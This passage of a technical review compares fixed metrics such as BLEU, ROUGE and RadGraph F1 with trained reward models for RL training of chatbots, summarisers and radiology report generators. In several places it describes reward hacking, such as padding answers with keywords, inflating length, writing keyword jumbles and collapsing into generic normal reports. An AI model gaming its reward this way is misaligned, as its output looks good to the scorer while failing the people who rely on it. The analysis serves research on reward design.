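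As a control, Chang and colleagues trained their Qwen models on general instructions with random rewards. The larger model did not improve meaningfully and the smaller one got worse. Jiang and colleagues found a similar result, with gains of 1.0 to 1.4 points from random rewards and 14.2 to 20.0 from BLEU. These controls rule out the possibility that GRPO produces the improvement regardless of the reward.

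They do not rule out a crude reward that is consistent but has little to do with quality. Chang and colleagues used the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Shao, Li and colleagues found that every non-random reward, including the one for wrong answers, clearly improved these models' performance in mathematics. Random rewards were less dependable, especially on smaller models. A comparison with random rewards could therefore fail to show that almost any consistent reward would help. A base model trained with BLEU might learn to stay on topic, use headings and stop at a sensible length without learning much about which answer is better.

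A stricter control would compute BLEU against the reference for a different request. This would keep the general style and length of the references but remove their relevant content. Rewards for format alone or length alone would further separate the possible causes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al.) also recommends such baselines, along with tests on several model families.

Two existing results indirectly suggest that BLEU conveyed something about content. BLEU added 3.1 points on Llama, where meaningless rewards rarely helped in mathematics, although this model had already seen the references. Factual precision was also higher on Qwen2.5-7B. The failure with Gemini's references is harder to interpret because their length may explain it.

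It is less certain how long BLEU training stays safe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse. BLEU's errors are systematic, so a model could learn to exploit them. The BLEU-trained models did not collapse within 1,250 steps, but that is a short run. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore longer training or larger models.

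## Summaries and long answers: where trained scorers beat ROUGE

BLEU came close to reward models on chatbot requests, but trained scorers have clearly beaten fixed metrics on other open-ended writing. Most of these comparisons used ROUGE as the fixed metric, and the oldest evidence comes from summarisation.

### Summaries judged by people

ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems fairly well, but its ability to rank individual summaries matters more for training because reinforcement learning rewards single outputs. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested this ability using human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the summaries people liked. The researchers then trained a scorer on the ratings. It correlated significantly better with the human judgements than ROUGE did, even though it read only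 the article and the summary, without a reference. Summarisers trained with this scorer as the reward also received higher human ratings than the best earlier systems.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with trained reward models by optimising summaries against each as hard as possible. The source texts were Reddit posts, and the short "TL;DR" summaries that posters had added served as references. The team trained the reward models on people's choices between pairs of summaries of the same post. These models took the post and the summary as input, but not the reference.

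The test used selection, not reinforcement learning. A generator wrote up to 2,048 candidate summaries of a post, the scorer picked one, and people judged the picks. More candidates give the scorer more chances to pick a summary that it overrates. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller number of candidates and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

ROUGE also became less useful as the generators improved. It agreed with people on about 57% of pairs written by models trained only to imitate the references, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The quality of the references probably explains much of this. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on feedback to the references, which the Reddit posters had written themselves. A copy of the reference gets the highest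 possible ROUGE score, so a summary that improves on the reference in different words scores lower.

The reward models had an advantage because they had learned from judgements of the same kind of post. But they also did well on news articles without further training. The larger one agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, while two people agreed with each other on 66.9%.

### PrefBERT, a small scorer that reads the reference

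In these summarisation studies, the trained scorer beat the fixed metric without using a reference. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, instead gave both the same references, which isolates the effect of training. Their scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and was trained on about 19,000 examples, each containing a reference, another answer and a rating of that answer from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads the two texts together and predicts the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It is not given the question, so the reference is its only information about the task.

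Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The roughly 29,500 training requests came from three collections:

- ELI5, questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with the users' answers as references
- Alpaca, instructions with answers by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model
- LongForm, documents written by people, for which language models had composed matching instructions

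The four rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which uses no reference. GPT-4 then rated answers to 3,346 other requests from the same collections, using the reference and a list of criteria that included conciseness. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the results for answers written by the 3-billion-parameter model, and an answer counts as good if its rating was at least 4 out of 5.

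| Training | GPT-4 rating | Good (GPT-4) | Human rating | Good (humans) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 53.2% | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 40.7% | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 47.9% | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 70.7% | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.99 | 71.6% | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 14.1% | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |

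By GPT-4's ratings, training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made the models worse. The drop was much larger for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose share of good answers fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. Training with PrefBERT raised the share to 65.4%, close to the 65.7% achieved with the general reward model, which is 20 times PrefBERT's size.

The human ratings are less clear. PrefBERT ranks first among the trained models, but only 0.05 points ahead of ROUGE-L, and training with ROUGE-L slightly improved the model. The figures also contain an error, because PrefBERT's ratings on the three collections are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, which can't average to the reported 3.36. If each collection counts equally, PrefBERT averages 3.55 and ROUGE-L 3.20, a lead of 0.35. The number of ratings is also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe 150 requests, but some of the overall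 percentages, such as 13.41% and 41.46%, are impossible with 150 ratings and fit 82. If there were only 82, PrefBERT's nine-point lead in good answers could be chance.

The human readers disagreed most with GPT-4 about the general reward model. They rated the model trained with it well below the one trained with ROUGE-L, so here a fixed metric did beat a trained scorer. The cause was the length of the answers. Within 60 training steps, the model trained with the general reward model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its reward rose as its answers grew longer. The answers averaged 710 words, so many were probably cut off. GPT-4 gave them top marks, even though its instructions asked for concise answers.

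Training with PrefBERT also changed the style of the answers. About 81% of them contained headings, lists or other formatting, compared with 29% before training and 22% with ROUGE-L. Li and colleagues found the PrefBERT answers more fluent and better organised, and described the ROUGE-L answers as generic and sometimes repetitive. Their examples show that fluent, well-organised answers can still contain false statements. When asked about a man named Jagadeesh Kanna, the model trained with PrefBERT described a technology entrepreneur, while the same model before training and a much larger Qwen model described a film actor. Li and colleagues praise the PrefBERT answer for its depth and context without checking who the man was. They did not measure factual accuracy separately, although that was where BLEU most clearly beat a reward model.

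### Why BLEU had done better

Yapei Chang worked on both this study and the BLEU experiments, but the two set-ups have little in common.

| | BLEU experiments | PrefBERT experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | base models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | finished assistants, 1.5 and 3 billion |
| Main fixed metric | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| References | Tulu 3, by people and chatbots | Reddit users, an older model, web documents |
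| Requests | 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores | about 29,500, not chosen by difficulty |
| Longest answer | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Answers per request | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluation | GPT-4.1 mini on four public benchmarks | GPT-4 and four authors on requests like those in training |

The choice of formula may explain part of the difference. In the BLEU experiments, a reward combining BLEU with ROUGE-L did worse than BLEU alone. But both studies also tested BERTScore, which raised a base model's average score by about ten points in one study but harmed both assistants in the other, so something besides the formula must also matter a lot.

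The references and the starting models are the most likely causes. Fine-tuning on the PrefBERT study's references cut the 3-billion-parameter model's share of good answers from 53.2% to 14.1%, so these references were much worse than what the model could already write. Li and colleagues describe many of the ELI5 answers as casual, poor or wrong. Fine-tuning did the most harm on ELI5, where the share of good answers fell by 63 points, compared with 27 on Alpaca. ROUGE-L training also did more harm on ELI5 than on Alpaca, for both model sizes. But in the BLEU experiments, fine-tuning on the references improved every model. A finished assistant may only pick up the faults of a mediocre answer, while a base model that often ignores the request can learn a lot from it.

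Li and colleagues suggest instead that the reward signal may have been too weak, because the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. However, GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow range of scores does harm only if the differences are mostly noise, which is more likely when all four answers are already competent.

The BLEU experiments used a shorter length limit than the PrefBERT study, so their reward model had less room to encourage padding. Under the longer limit, this weakness became visible, and readers who disliked long answers penalised the padding.

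### Rewarding parts of the reference

Jiang and colleagues kept a fixed formula instead of training a scorer like PrefBERT. They argue that BLEU gives noisy rewards because it misses the key content of an answer. When BLEU compares whole answers, matching "as well as the" counts for as much as matching a four-word name. Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), therefore scores only selected parts of the reference.

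Before training starts, the language model GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks short keywords for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The model also writes a few small programs that check whether an answer resembles the reference in style, such as its length, number of paragraphs or use of lists, and it gives each check a weight.

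During training no language model is involved in the scoring. For each key point m, a program finds the keywords in the reference and in the output, keeping their order and any repetitions. This gives two sequences, $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$. The content reward uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, and averages over the M key points:

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|)}.$$

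When there are several references, each key point gets the score of its best match. The style reward is the total weight of the checks the output passes, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Suppose the keywords for one key point are "Meta", "October" and "2021", in that order. An output that contains each once, in order, scores 1. An output that repeats the whole series three times scores only 0.33, because its three matches are divided by the length of the longer sequence, which is nine keywords. Without this division, repetition would not lower the score. But the rule can also penalize a true statement for its word order. "In 2021 the company became Meta" has two of the keywords in reverse order, so only one counts as a match and it also scores 0.33.

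Jiang and colleagues used three references for each of their 10,000 requests. The Skywork reward model in their comparison led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. The table gives averages over five tests of instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama-3.1-8B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
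| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning, same 10,000 requests | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 requests | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

RLVRR beats BLEU by about seven to eight points and the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5. It also beats fine-tuning on ten times as many requests. The scoring formula has no learned parameters, so this is another case of a fixed metric outperforming a reward model, although a language model had to select what the formula measures.

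On the two Qwen models, most of RLVRR's lead over the reward model comes from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit. RLVRR leads by 3.6 to 5.6 points on these benchmarks, but by only 0.8 to 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers. Training with checks on length and formatting may especially help with tests of constraints.

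The Llama results also complicate the explanation based on poor references. BLEU made the Llama model slightly worse, even though fine-tuning on references for the same requests improved it. Good references are therefore not enough for BLEU to help a model that already follows instructions. BLEU raised the model's Arena-Hard score by 5.3 points but lowered IFEval by 7.6 and FollowBench by 4.4. Similarity to one good answer is a poor guide to whether an output obeys a specific constraint, since breaking the constraint may change only a few words.

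By removing or replacing parts of the reward, Jiang and colleagues measured what each part contributes on the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords without key points | 30.2 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| 15% of words, chosen by TF-IDF | 27.4 |
| 15% of words, chosen at random | 27.0 |
| BLEU, for comparison | 23.8 |
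| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition | 17.8 |

TF-IDF is an old formula that favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. Even words chosen at random, excluding common function words such as "the", did 3.2 points better than BLEU when combined with the style reward. Selection by a language model therefore accounts for about four of the 7.3 points between BLEU and RLVRR. The rest must come from other changes, such as ignoring function words and scoring style separately.

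The lowest score in the table came from using a simple formula, the share of keywords present, as the content reward. The model learned to exploit it by writing very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. The average fell by 13.3 points, slightly more than it did with no content reward. Training with the reward model led to a milder form of the same problem, as answers kept getting longer. With the full RLVRR reward, length rose at first and then fell.

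RLVRR's advantage over the reward model also depends on which model writes the references. When Llama3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini for both the references and the preparation, the average on the 3-billion-parameter model was 28.9, almost the same as the reward model's 28.8. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the preparation costs only $21.36 for all 10,000 requests, including the extra references.

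### Reward models that read a reference

The reward model in that comparison had no reference, so RLVRR's lead could come from having more information. A fairer test would use a large reward model that is also given a reference. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a model, POLAR, and measured how much the reference contributes.

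POLAR first learns to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. For each prompt x, one model writes two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model writes a third, b. With $a_1$ as the reference, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, but the preferred text is the one by the same writer rather than one chosen by a person. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such text with 184 models and training checkpoints. The scorer learns to detect similarities between texts that are worded differently, which BLEU and ROUGE can't do. In a second stage, people rank three answers to a request. The best answer becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second above the third.

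Dou and colleagues used POLAR as the reward to train four assistant models, then tested them on 20 benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR beat all five rival reward models, which had no references during this training. Its lead over the strongest rival, which had 72 billion parameters, ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 points.

To separate the causes, they also trained two simpler reward models on the same human rankings. One used a reference but skipped the first stage of training, and the other had neither the reference nor that stage. The table gives the average scores of an InternLM3 assistant, which started at 56.49.

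| Reward model | 1.8B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, no first stage | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Reference, no first stage | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Reference and first stage (POLAR) | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The reference alone adds 1.9 points for the small reward model and 1.0 for the larger one, about a third of POLAR's total advantage over an ordinary reward model. The first stage of training adds the remaining 3.2 and 2.4 points, though it also relies on a reference, because the scorer needs a text to compare with.

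These figures suggest that fixed metrics beat ordinary reward models partly because they have access to a reference, and that learned parameters are not a handicap in themselves. A reward model given the same reference also improves. PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L under GPT-4's ratings supports the same conclusion, because both scorers use identical references. Neither result settles whether POLAR would beat a well-designed formula such as RLVRR's, since POLAR was compared only with reward models.

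Training with POLAR also makes better use of references than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning the InternLM3 assistant and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on the same references left their average scores almost unchanged, at 56.4 and 54.7, while training with POLAR raised them to 63.2 and 60.9. BLEU had shown no such advantage over fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

POLAR takes far more computation than a formula. The first stage for the larger model took 912 specialised processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, although a finished model can be reused. References require further resources, and Dou and colleagues are exploring whether one reference could serve several requests. Their early tests suggest that POLAR can still score correct answers higher when the reference belongs to another request with a similar line of reasoning, where BLEU and ROUGE would have little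 wording to match.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) later used POLAR as part of the reward for writing peer reviews of research papers in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, with reviews by human experts as the references. They rejected BLEU and ROUGE partly because both scored Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, as high as or higher than much stronger commercial models. BLEU with n-grams up to four words gave Qwen3-30B 0.018 and GPT-5.2 0.008. POLAR ranked GPT-5.2 above Qwen3-30B, but both POLAR and a second learned scorer ranked Qwen3-30B above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any objection to BLEU on these grounds also applies to the learned scorers.

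## Chest X-ray reports: BLEU against clinical scorers

Chest X-ray reports describe the same organs in much the same phrases, unlike peer reviews and answers to Reddit questions, which vary widely in wording. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a report generator with BLEU-4 (BLEU with n-grams of up to four words) and with two scorers of medical content, RadGraph F1 and CheXpert F1. BLEU-4 was the best reward, even when the final reports were scored for medical content.

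None of the three rewards is a model trained on preferences, which Guo and colleagues avoided because radiologists' preference labels are expensive. All three compare the output with the same radiologist-written report, so BLEU's lead here can't come from having a reference, as it might against an ordinary reward model.

### What the clinical scorers measure

RadGraph F1 compares the medical facts in two reports. A neural network marks the entities in each report and the relations between them, such as an observation's location in the body. *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization* (2022) lists four kinds of entity: anatomy, and observations that are definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The score is the F1 of the overlap between the two sets of facts.

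Versions of RadGraph F1 differ in strictness. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three of them. The loosest matches the text and label of each entity, the next also checks for outgoing relations, and the strictest compares the type and target of each relation. Unlike BLEU, RadGraph F1 can represent negation. In "the heart size is not normal", a correct extraction would mark "normal" as definitely absent, so it would not match "normal" in a report that says the heart size is normal.

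The RadGraph extractor was trained on 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. *RadGraph* (2021) reports that it finds relations with an F1 of 0.82 in one collection of reports and 0.73 in another. The annotations record what each report states, not how good it is. RadGraph F1 is therefore a fixed formula applied to the output of a trained extractor.

CheXpert F1 is much coarser. A labeller assigns each report to 14 categories, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumonia, support devices and "no finding". Guo and colleagues count a positive label as 1 and everything else, including "uncertain", as 0. Suppose the reference is positive for cardiomegaly and support devices, and the output mentions only the devices. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The labels don't record severity or the side of the body, so putting pneumonia in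 the wrong lung doesn't lower the score.

It is unclear which labeller produced the scores. The paper links to the original CheXpert labeller, which uses hand-written rules and would make CheXpert F1 a fixed metric. But *REVA-PO Weights*, the page for the released models, lists a CheXbert file as part of the training and evaluation pipeline. CheXbert is a neural network that assigns the same labels. Neither labeller was trained to judge report quality.

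### BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1 as rewards

The generator was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned it on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays and reports from one American hospital. A separate image classifier added a list of likely diseases to the prompt during part of this fine-tuning and all of the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a modified GRPO, with four candidate reports per X-ray and nine passes over 10,000 examples.

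| Measure | Before | RadGraph F1 reward | BLEU-4 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.280 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.293 |
| METEOR | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
| CheXpert precision | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.569 |
| CheXpert recall | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.455 |
| CheXpert F1 | 0.474 | 0.480 | 0.506 |
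| RadGraph F1 | 0.220 | improved | 0.246 |

METEOR is another word-matching metric that also accepts word stems and synonyms. As expected, BLEU training gives better text-overlap scores. The CheXpert results are more informative because neither of these runs trained on CheXpert F1. BLEU training raised CheXpert F1 by 0.032, and RadGraph training raised it by only 0.006.

Some of BLEU's medical benefit does not depend on the classifier's hints. In a version that skipped fine-tuning with the classifier, BLEU training still raised CheXpert recall from 0.353 to 0.393.

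BLEU's lead over RadGraph F1 depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues added two safeguards to GRPO. The first adjusts the penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the generator, loosening it for good reports that the frozen copy had low confidence in and tightening it for bad ones. The second resets both the generator and the frozen copy to the best version so far every three passes. BLEU training reached a CheXpert F1 of 0.484 with a constant penalty and 0.481 without the resets, both almost the same as the 0.480 from RadGraph training. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they tuned the safeguards separately for RadGraph F1, and they give one result per reward, without error ranges.

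The rule for choosing the best version also favours BLEU. It uses a weighted average of validation scores, in which RadGraph F1 gets a tenth of the weight of each text-overlap score. If the RadGraph run used the same rule, every reset returned it to the version whose wording was closest to the references, even if a later version was more medically accurate.

### Scrambled keywords

Guo and colleagues argue that RadGraph F1 rewards lists of medical keywords. In their example, the reference report has four findings: clear lungs, no effusion (fluid around the lungs) or pneumonia, a normal-sized heart and intact bones. One candidate report states all four in readable sentences, while the other is a jumble of repeated words from the reference that begins "lungs lungs clear clear".

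| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Scrambled keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

RadGraph F1 probably penalises the readable report for its synonyms. The report uses "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable" where the reference has a normal heart size, and "osseous abnormalities" where the reference has bony structures. The scrambled text copies the reference's terms, and the extractor still recognises many of them even though the text is ungrammatical.

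BLEU penalises the same synonyms, but it also checks word order. Its score of 0.167 can be reproduced by splitting the text only at spaces, so that "No" and "no" count as different words, as do "pneumonia" with and without a full stop. The readable report then matches 9 of 20 words, 5 of 19 pairs, 3 of 18 triples and 1 of 17 four-word sequences. The reference has 22 words, so

$$\text{BLEU}=e^{\,1-22/20}\left(\frac{9}{20}\cdot\frac{5}{19}\cdot\frac{3}{18}\cdot\frac{1}{17}\right)^{1/4}=0.905\times 0.185=0.167.$$

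The only four-word match is the sentence about the lungs. The two sentences about the heart and bones are correct, but the only word they share with the reference is "is". The scrambled text shares just two word pairs with the reference, "heart size" and "bony structures", and nothing longer, so it would score zero without smoothing.

The example shows that RadGraph F1 can rank nonsense above a good report, but not that training with it leads a model to write nonsense. The model trained with RadGraph F1 improved slightly on every text-overlap score, which it is unlikely to have done by producing keyword lists. The drift penalty may have prevented such lists, or the selection rule may have discarded the versions of the model that produced them.

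### How often BLEU and CheXpert F1 agree

To explain how a word-matching formula could improve diagnoses, Guo and colleagues measured how often BLEU and CheXpert F1 would push the generator in the same direction. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation X-rays and computed every report's GRPO advantage under both scorers. The sign agreement is the share of reports whose two advantages have the same sign:

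$$P_{\text{sign}}=\frac{1}{4\times 2130}\sum_{i=1}^{2130}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(A^{\text{BLEU}}_{i,j})=\text{sign}(A^{\text{F1}}_{i,j})\big].$$

It was 0.756 before the BLEU training and 0.805 after. The two scorers also picked the same best report of the four in 61.9% of cases before training and 78.2% after. Random picks would agree about 25% of the time.

The figures from before training are good evidence that BLEU carries diagnostic information on these reports. For roughly three quarters of the sampled reports, an update based on BLEU goes in the same direction as one based on CheXpert F1. But agreement with CheXpert F1 is only a stand-in for medical accuracy, because the labels cover 14 categories and no radiologist checked the reports.

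The rise after training is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked. But reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs more alike, and identical reports inflate both measures of agreement. If all four reports are the same, every advantage is zero under both scorers, which counts as agreement. A program that breaks ties by taking the first report would also pick the same "best" report for both. Excluding ties would show how much of the rise they account for.

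### Why training with CheXpert F1 collapsed

Training with CheXpert F1 consistently collapsed early, so the results do not include it. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward's high variance within a group of four reports, which they say made the updates erratic.

This explanation conflicts with their training formula. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so CheXpert F1 scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as BLEU scores of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14. A wide spread therefore can't enlarge the updates by itself. Razin and colleagues argue that a wider spread of rewards can actually speed up learning.

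Under CheXpert F1, a small change in wording, from "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia", may switch a label from 1 to 0 and reverse the ranking of two nearly identical reports. In many other groups, all four reports may have the same labels and provide no signal. The score also ignores grammar, so it doesn't correct a model whose language is deteriorating.

*EditGRPO* (2025) gives a different cause for collapse in this field. Normal X-rays vastly outnumber abnormal ones, so a model can earn a high average reward by writing a generic normal report for every patient. CheXpert F1 may make this especially easy, because any wording that earns the label "no finding" gets full marks for a healthy patient. BLEU gives such a report only partial credit unless it matches the radiologist's phrasing.

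Training collapsed with BLEU as the reward as well as with CheXpert F1. Without the drift penalty, the BLEU reward fell towards zero early in training, and without the resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. Outputs from the failed CheXpert runs would help to identify the cause of those collapses, but Guo and colleagues show none. Fluent reports that always described normal findings would suggest that the imbalance in the data was the cause, while broken sentences would suggest a reward that doesn't measure language quality.

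### Clinical rewards that worked

Other researchers have trained report generators successfully with clinical rewards. The closest comparison is *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025), whose main reward was RadCliQ. This metric combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of two reports' CheXbert representations. Its developers fitted the weights to the errors that radiologists had found in reports, so RadCliQ is itself a trained metric, although it has few parameters of its own.

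Gundersen and colleagues started from RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps.

| Measure | Before | After RadCliQ training |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 26.0 | 29.9 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| CheXbert F1, all labels pooled | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| CheXbert F1, average over categories | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 19.0 | 25.8 |
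| GREEN | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 1.14 | 0.86 |

Several of these measures are part of the reward, so their improvement is weak evidence that the reports got better. GREEN, which uses a language model to find errors in reports, also improved, though it was not part of the reward.

Gundersen and colleagues then repeated the training with BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for single sentences. Training with RadCliQ gave the best results on four of the seven measures, but training with GLEU also improved all seven, and both GLEU and BERTScore beat RadCliQ on GREEN. The researchers suspect that longer reports explain part of that lead, because GREEN can give longer reports higher scores. Overall, the trained metric, RadCliQ, did better than the fixed one, GLEU, but four wins out of seven is a modest lead given that the measures include RadCliQ itself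 and two of its components.

RadGraph F1 did badly as the only reward, improving only its own score and leading to very short reports. This supports Guo and colleagues' preference for n-gram matching over RadGraph F1, although the model exploited the reward by leaving things out, while their example adds repeated keywords. The drift penalty may explain why the damage was greater here. Gundersen and colleagues set its weight to 0.01, compared with a base value of 0.10 in the BLEU study, so their generator had more freedom to exploit the reward.

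RadCliQ worked well even though it contains RadGraph F1. Its other components probably limit the exploit of dropping most of a report, since that also lowers BERTScore, which compares every word. Other recent systems also combine several signals. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* adds RadGraph scores to rewards based on CheXbert labels and gives rare findings extra weight. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) mixes BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L with a clinical score and keeps a small share of ordinary next-word training.

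Some researchers have instead changed how the reward uses medical findings. *MRG-R1* (2025) trains with GRPO on the cosine similarity between the key findings in the output and the reference, and adds a reward for correct format. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) treats correct, missed and unsupported findings differently, and reports consistent gains on two X-ray collections. *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on checking individual facts. The collapse with CheXpert F1 therefore does not justify rejecting clinical rewards in general. However, these studies differ in their starting models, data and safeguards, and none compares its reward with BLEU-4 under Guo and colleagues' training method.

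### Why formulaic reports suit n-gram matching

Radiologists reuse whole phrases, such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and tend to cover the lungs, heart and bones in every report. A generator fine-tuned on these reports learns the phrases. When it writes four reports on the same X-ray, they share much of their wording, and many of the remaining differences concern the findings, so n-gram overlap partly measures agreement on the findings. Overlap may be less useful for open-ended requests, where four good answers may differ mainly in style.

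BLEU can also detect details that the CheXpert labels leave out. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model placed a patch of pneumonia in the left lower lung before reinforcement learning, but correctly placed it on the right after BLEU training. In another, the BLEU-trained model described an enlarged heart as mild rather than "moderate" and dropped several findings that were not in the reference. Both versions of each report could have received the same labels for pneumonia or cardiomegaly.

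The size of the penalty for such an error is easy to calculate. Take a 50-word report that is identical to the reference except that one word in the middle, "right", has become "left". The change breaks one single word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences:

$$\text{BLEU}=\left(\frac{49}{50}\cdot\frac{47}{49}\cdot\frac{45}{48}\cdot\frac{43}{47}\right)^{1/4}=0.95.$$

A 0.05 drop in BLEU is small, but GRPO enlarges it if the reports in the group are otherwise similar. However, replacing "seen" with "noted" in the middle of a sentence lowers BLEU exactly as much as naming the wrong lung. BLEU is useful only when wrong findings cause more mismatches than harmless rewording does.

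Even in this narrow genre, the overlap is far from complete, with best BLEU-4 scores of 0.143 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.199 on IU-Xray, a smaller collection from Indiana. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single hospital, so the agreement between BLEU and the medical labels also depends on local phrasing. Radiologists elsewhere may describe the same normal heart as "unremarkable" or "not enlarged", and a reward based on their reports would then reflect more differences of style. *REVA-PO Weights* warns that the results do not establish how well the models work at other institutions.

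## Doctors' consultation notes: edit distance against embedding metrics

Doctors write a note after each consultation, and software can now draft it from a recording. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 automatic metrics for evaluating such drafts. Levenshtein distance, counted in characters, was a better predictor than BERTScore of how long doctors needed to correct a draft.

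This is an older result, and the drafts came from BART, a small language model by current standards. BERTScore was never trained on quality judgements, so beating it is not a win over a reward model. The case mainly concerns how well a formula fits what it has to predict.

### How the doctors judged the notes

The recordings were 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each, acted out from case cards. Ten versions of BART, fine-tuned on real consultations, drafted the part of the note that covers the patient's history. Moramarco and colleagues varied the versions so that the drafts would contain different kinds of error.

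Five general practitioners each worked through all 57 consultations. For each one, they listened to the recording and took notes, corrected five candidate notes in an editor that timed them, and then listed each candidate's incorrect statements and omissions. The BART models generated four of the candidates. The doctor who held the consultation wrote the fifth, but the evaluators did not know this.

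The evaluators spent an average of 136 seconds correcting a generated draft and 97 correcting the doctor's own note. They found 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions per draft, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. Some of what they counted as errors reflects differences of style, because some doctors record everything and others only the essentials. The evaluators agreed poorly on the number of omissions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They agreed better on how the notes ranked by correction time, at 0.54.

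The number of omissions correlated more strongly with correction time (0.781) than the number of incorrect statements did (0.599), perhaps because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a wrong one. The sum of the two counts had a correlation of 0.829.

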